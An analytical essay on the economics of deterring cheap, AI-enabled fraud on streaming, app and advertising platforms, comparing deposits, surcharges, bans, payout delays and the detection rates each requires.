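If an attempt costs $1 and gains 50 cents when the platform misses it, it is never profitable, and the platform doesn't need a sanction. If the same attempt costs a tenth of a cent, withholding the earnings deters only the clumsiest abusers, because the platform has to catch 99.8% of attempts to make them unprofitable. Adding a 50% surcharge lowers that to about 67%. Requiring a forfeitable $10 deposit on each attempt lowers it to about 5%.

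The effect of a ban depends on how many attempts the operator makes under each identity. If returning costs k and the operator makes n attempts before losing the account, the ban costs k/n per attempt. If a replacement account costs $20, the ban costs 50 cents per attempt over 40 attempts, which is enough to cancel the whole gain, but only 2 cents per attempt over 1,000. An operator with AI tools may be able to make all 1,000 before the platform examines the first.

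The table shows the share of attempts that the platform must catch before paying, assuming it withholds the earnings it recognises as fake and collects whatever it charges. In the rows for a ban and a single deposit, the operator finishes all the attempts before losing the account.

| Design | Detection needed, 100 attempts per identity | Detection needed, 10,000 attempts per identity |
|---|---|---|
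| Withholding earnings only | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 50% surcharge | 67% | 67% |
| Ban, with a $20 replacement | 60% | 99.4% |
| One $10 deposit per identity | 80% | 99.6% |
| $10 deposit per attempt | 5% | 5% |
| Payout delay, each attempt judged separately | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Payout delay, one detection forfeits the whole balance | 6% | 0.06% |
| Distributor charged $10 per detected attempt | 2.5% | 0.025% |

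A payout delay makes the detection rate the platform needs easier to reach, without changing that rate. Three independent monthly checks that each catch 87% of attempts would together catch 99.8%. The delay becomes a much stronger deterrent if the operator loses everything in the account after one detection, because each additional attempt then puts the earnings from all the others at risk.

The last row shows when unrecovered charges exceed the $25 a year that the distributor in the earlier example earns per account. The distributor then has a strong reason to limit uploads or ask for a deposit.

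The table shows that a sanction has to grow with whatever the abuser can multiply. An operator who can add tracks will outgrow a charge per account, and one who can add accounts will outgrow any allowance per account. The sanction also has to be large enough relative to the gain. The 50% surcharge grows with every attempt, but it is small compared with the gain, so it still requires a detection rate of 67%.

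Making attempts even cheaper hardly changes these thresholds. With the 50% surcharge, the required detection rate is 53% when an attempt costs 10 cents, 65% when it costs 1 cent and 67% when it is free. Cheaper attempts have a larger effect on how many attempts an operator can afford, which is why bans and single deposits weaken so much in the table.

If identities are cheap, an operator can avoid losing a large balance by making only a few attempts under each one. When one detection forfeits the whole balance and a new identity costs 10 cents, an operator who makes one attempt per identity can profit until the platform catches about 80% of attempts. If a new identity costs $20, no number of attempts per identity is profitable once the platform catches about 1%. Holding the money and verifying the person therefore deter abuse much more effectively together than either does alone.

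### Finding the limit by trial and error

When attempts cost little, an operator can also use them to find out where enforcement begins. Pye, an artist manager who studied streaming fraud at postgraduate level, says it "always starts small, testing the waters". Thieves similarly test stolen payment cards with small purchases before making large ones.

Suppose a service removes any new track whose daily plays exceed some threshold between 1 and 1,000. An operator can release 1,000 tracks, give each a different number of daily plays, and see which survive. At a tenth of a cent per track, the experiment costs $1. It also removes much of the benefit of a payout delay described earlier, because the operator has to wait for only one payment to learn the threshold.

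A $10 deposit on each track makes this much more expensive. If the limit is 500 plays, the operator loses 500 deposits, or $5,000. The operator can spend less by testing one track at 500 plays, then another halfway through the remaining range, and so on. This takes about ten tracks and perhaps $50 in lost deposits, but with a two-month payout delay it takes 20 months, and by then the service may well have changed the limit.

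Neither safeguard makes the information worthless. If the operator can use it on 100,000 tracks, even $5,000 comes to only 5 cents a track. A service can make the results less useful by varying the limit between accounts and over time, so that the operator learns less about the next track from one that survives. The limit would have to stay within a range that honest musicians rarely reach, or some of them would lose music to a measure meant for the operator.

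### Gains too small to pursue

A 50-cent gain may be too small to investigate. If a reviewer costs $20 an hour and spends three minutes on a case, each review costs $1, twice what the attempt could earn. An operator could make a million attempts for $1,000, and reviewing them all would cost the platform $1 million.

Apple may be under some of this pressure, though not necessarily from abusers. TechSpot reports that developers have complained of slower app approvals. Apple denies the slowdown and says it approves 90% of apps within 48 hours.

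Rules that ignore small offences can make the problem worse. Spotify's fee applies only when nearly all of a track's plays are fake, and a ban that requires several strikes may never reach an operator who makes only one attempt per account. Attempts that cost a tenth of a cent and earn a penny when they succeed are still profitable when the platform catches 89% of them. The platform can't afford to pursue each penny separately, even though a million of them add up to $10,000, which is too much to ignore.

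A platform can add up small offences before deciding whether they matter. Ten thousand 50-cent attempts that share a payout account make a $5,000 case, which is worth a few hours of investigation.

A minimum payout also helps. If a service pays out only once an account has earned $10, an operator needs 20 successful 50-cent attempts under the same identity before receiving anything. This gives the platform more attempts to compare and a balance it can withhold. Honest beginners wait longer for their first payment but keep their earnings.

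Rather than charge for tracks, Deezer now takes down AI-made tracks that have been used for fraud and those that nobody has played for six months. The first rule depends on Deezer noticing the fraud, and a deleted track is cheap to replace. The second will reduce clutter, but an operator can defeat it by playing each track once every few months.

### Honest people with many uploads

Honest users would also have to pay a deposit on every attempt, and those who upload the most would pay the most. At the earlier interest rate of 1% a month, holding $10 for two months costs an honest musician 20 cents. That is trivial for a hit but is 40% of the earnings of a track that makes 50 cents. If Deezer received 90,000 honest tracks a day and held $10 on each for 60 days, musicians would have $54 million tied up at any time.

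The rules for forfeiting a deposit matter at least as much as its size. Apple rejected 2,093,244 of the 9,100,620 app submissions it reviewed in 2025, and approved 387,087 submissions after first rejecting them. If every rejection had cost the developer a $10 deposit, Apple would have taken about $3.9 million over submissions it eventually accepted. Its most common reason for rejection was performance, which has little to do with fraud. A platform should therefore keep a deposit only after finding abuse.

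Forfeiting a whole balance after one detection is harsher still. Even if a platform wrongly flagged only one honest track in 10,000, a label with 1,000 tracks would have about a 10% chance of at least one false flag. The label could lose its whole balance over a single mistake, or because a rival bought fake plays for one of its songs. AdSense publishers sued Google over a similar practice. A platform could reduce the risk by holding the balance after the first flag and taking it only after a person has confirmed the abuse.

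Better detection allows a much smaller deposit. To deter the 50-cent attempt, the platform needs a deposit of about $9.50 if it catches 5% of attempts, $2 if it catches 20% and 50 cents if it catches half. Two months' interest on a 50-cent deposit costs the musician a penny.

A platform could also exempt a verified person's first few uploads from the deposit. Most hobbyists would then never pay one, while an operator with 10,000 tracks would pay for nearly all of them. The exemption works only if the platform has made new identities expensive. If re-entry costs $20, an operator gains nothing from ten free attempts, which can earn at most $5, and the platform could safely allow almost 40. But if a new identity costs 10 cents, even one free attempt is worth taking.

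### Whether detection keeps up

The technology that makes attempts cheap may also make them easier to catch. Deezer says its software misses about two in 1,000 AI-made tracks and wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human-made ones. At 90,000 AI-made tracks a day, it would miss about 180. These error rates are low, but they apply to recognising AI music, not to detecting fake plays.

Advertising fraud shows some signs of falling. PPC Land (2026) reports that DoubleVerify's measured rate of fraud and invalid traffic fell in 2025 by 41% in North America and 45% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Those figures cover campaigns that DoubleVerify monitored, so they may reflect better filtering before the ads ran rather than fewer attempts. They could also reflect bots that DoubleVerify no longer recognises. The research firm Adalytics alleged in 2025 that DoubleVerify regularly missed bots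 running in data centres, which led to litigation between the two companies.

Progress may also be uneven. DoubleVerify (2026) itself reports a 140% rise in fraud schemes aimed at internet-connected televisions. The number of schemes doesn't show how much money they took, but the rise suggests that operators are still finding targets worth attacking.

Apple's account figures are also ambiguous. heise online's *Apple on App Store fraud numbers* reports that blocked attempts to create fraudulent customer accounts rose from 711 million in 2024 to 1.1 billion in 2025, while the number of accounts Apple deactivated after they were created fell from about 130 million to 40.4 million. Better screening at registration seems the most likely explanation, but as with the counts of banned developers, weaker detection afterwards could also have reduced deactivations.

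Legitimate AI agents could make abuse harder to detect even if detection software keeps improving. HUMAN Security points out that an agent that browses quickly and completes a purchase may be a shopping assistant or part of a fraud, and the two may look the same. An ad network can still refuse to charge advertisers for such an agent's clicks, but it has much less reason to fine the publisher.

Nobody yet knows whether detection will improve faster than disguise, so it matters how much detection each design needs to deter abuse. If a platform's detection rate fell from 70% to 60%, the 50% surcharge would stop deterring the 50-cent attempt, whereas the $10 deposit on each attempt would still work at a rate of 10%.
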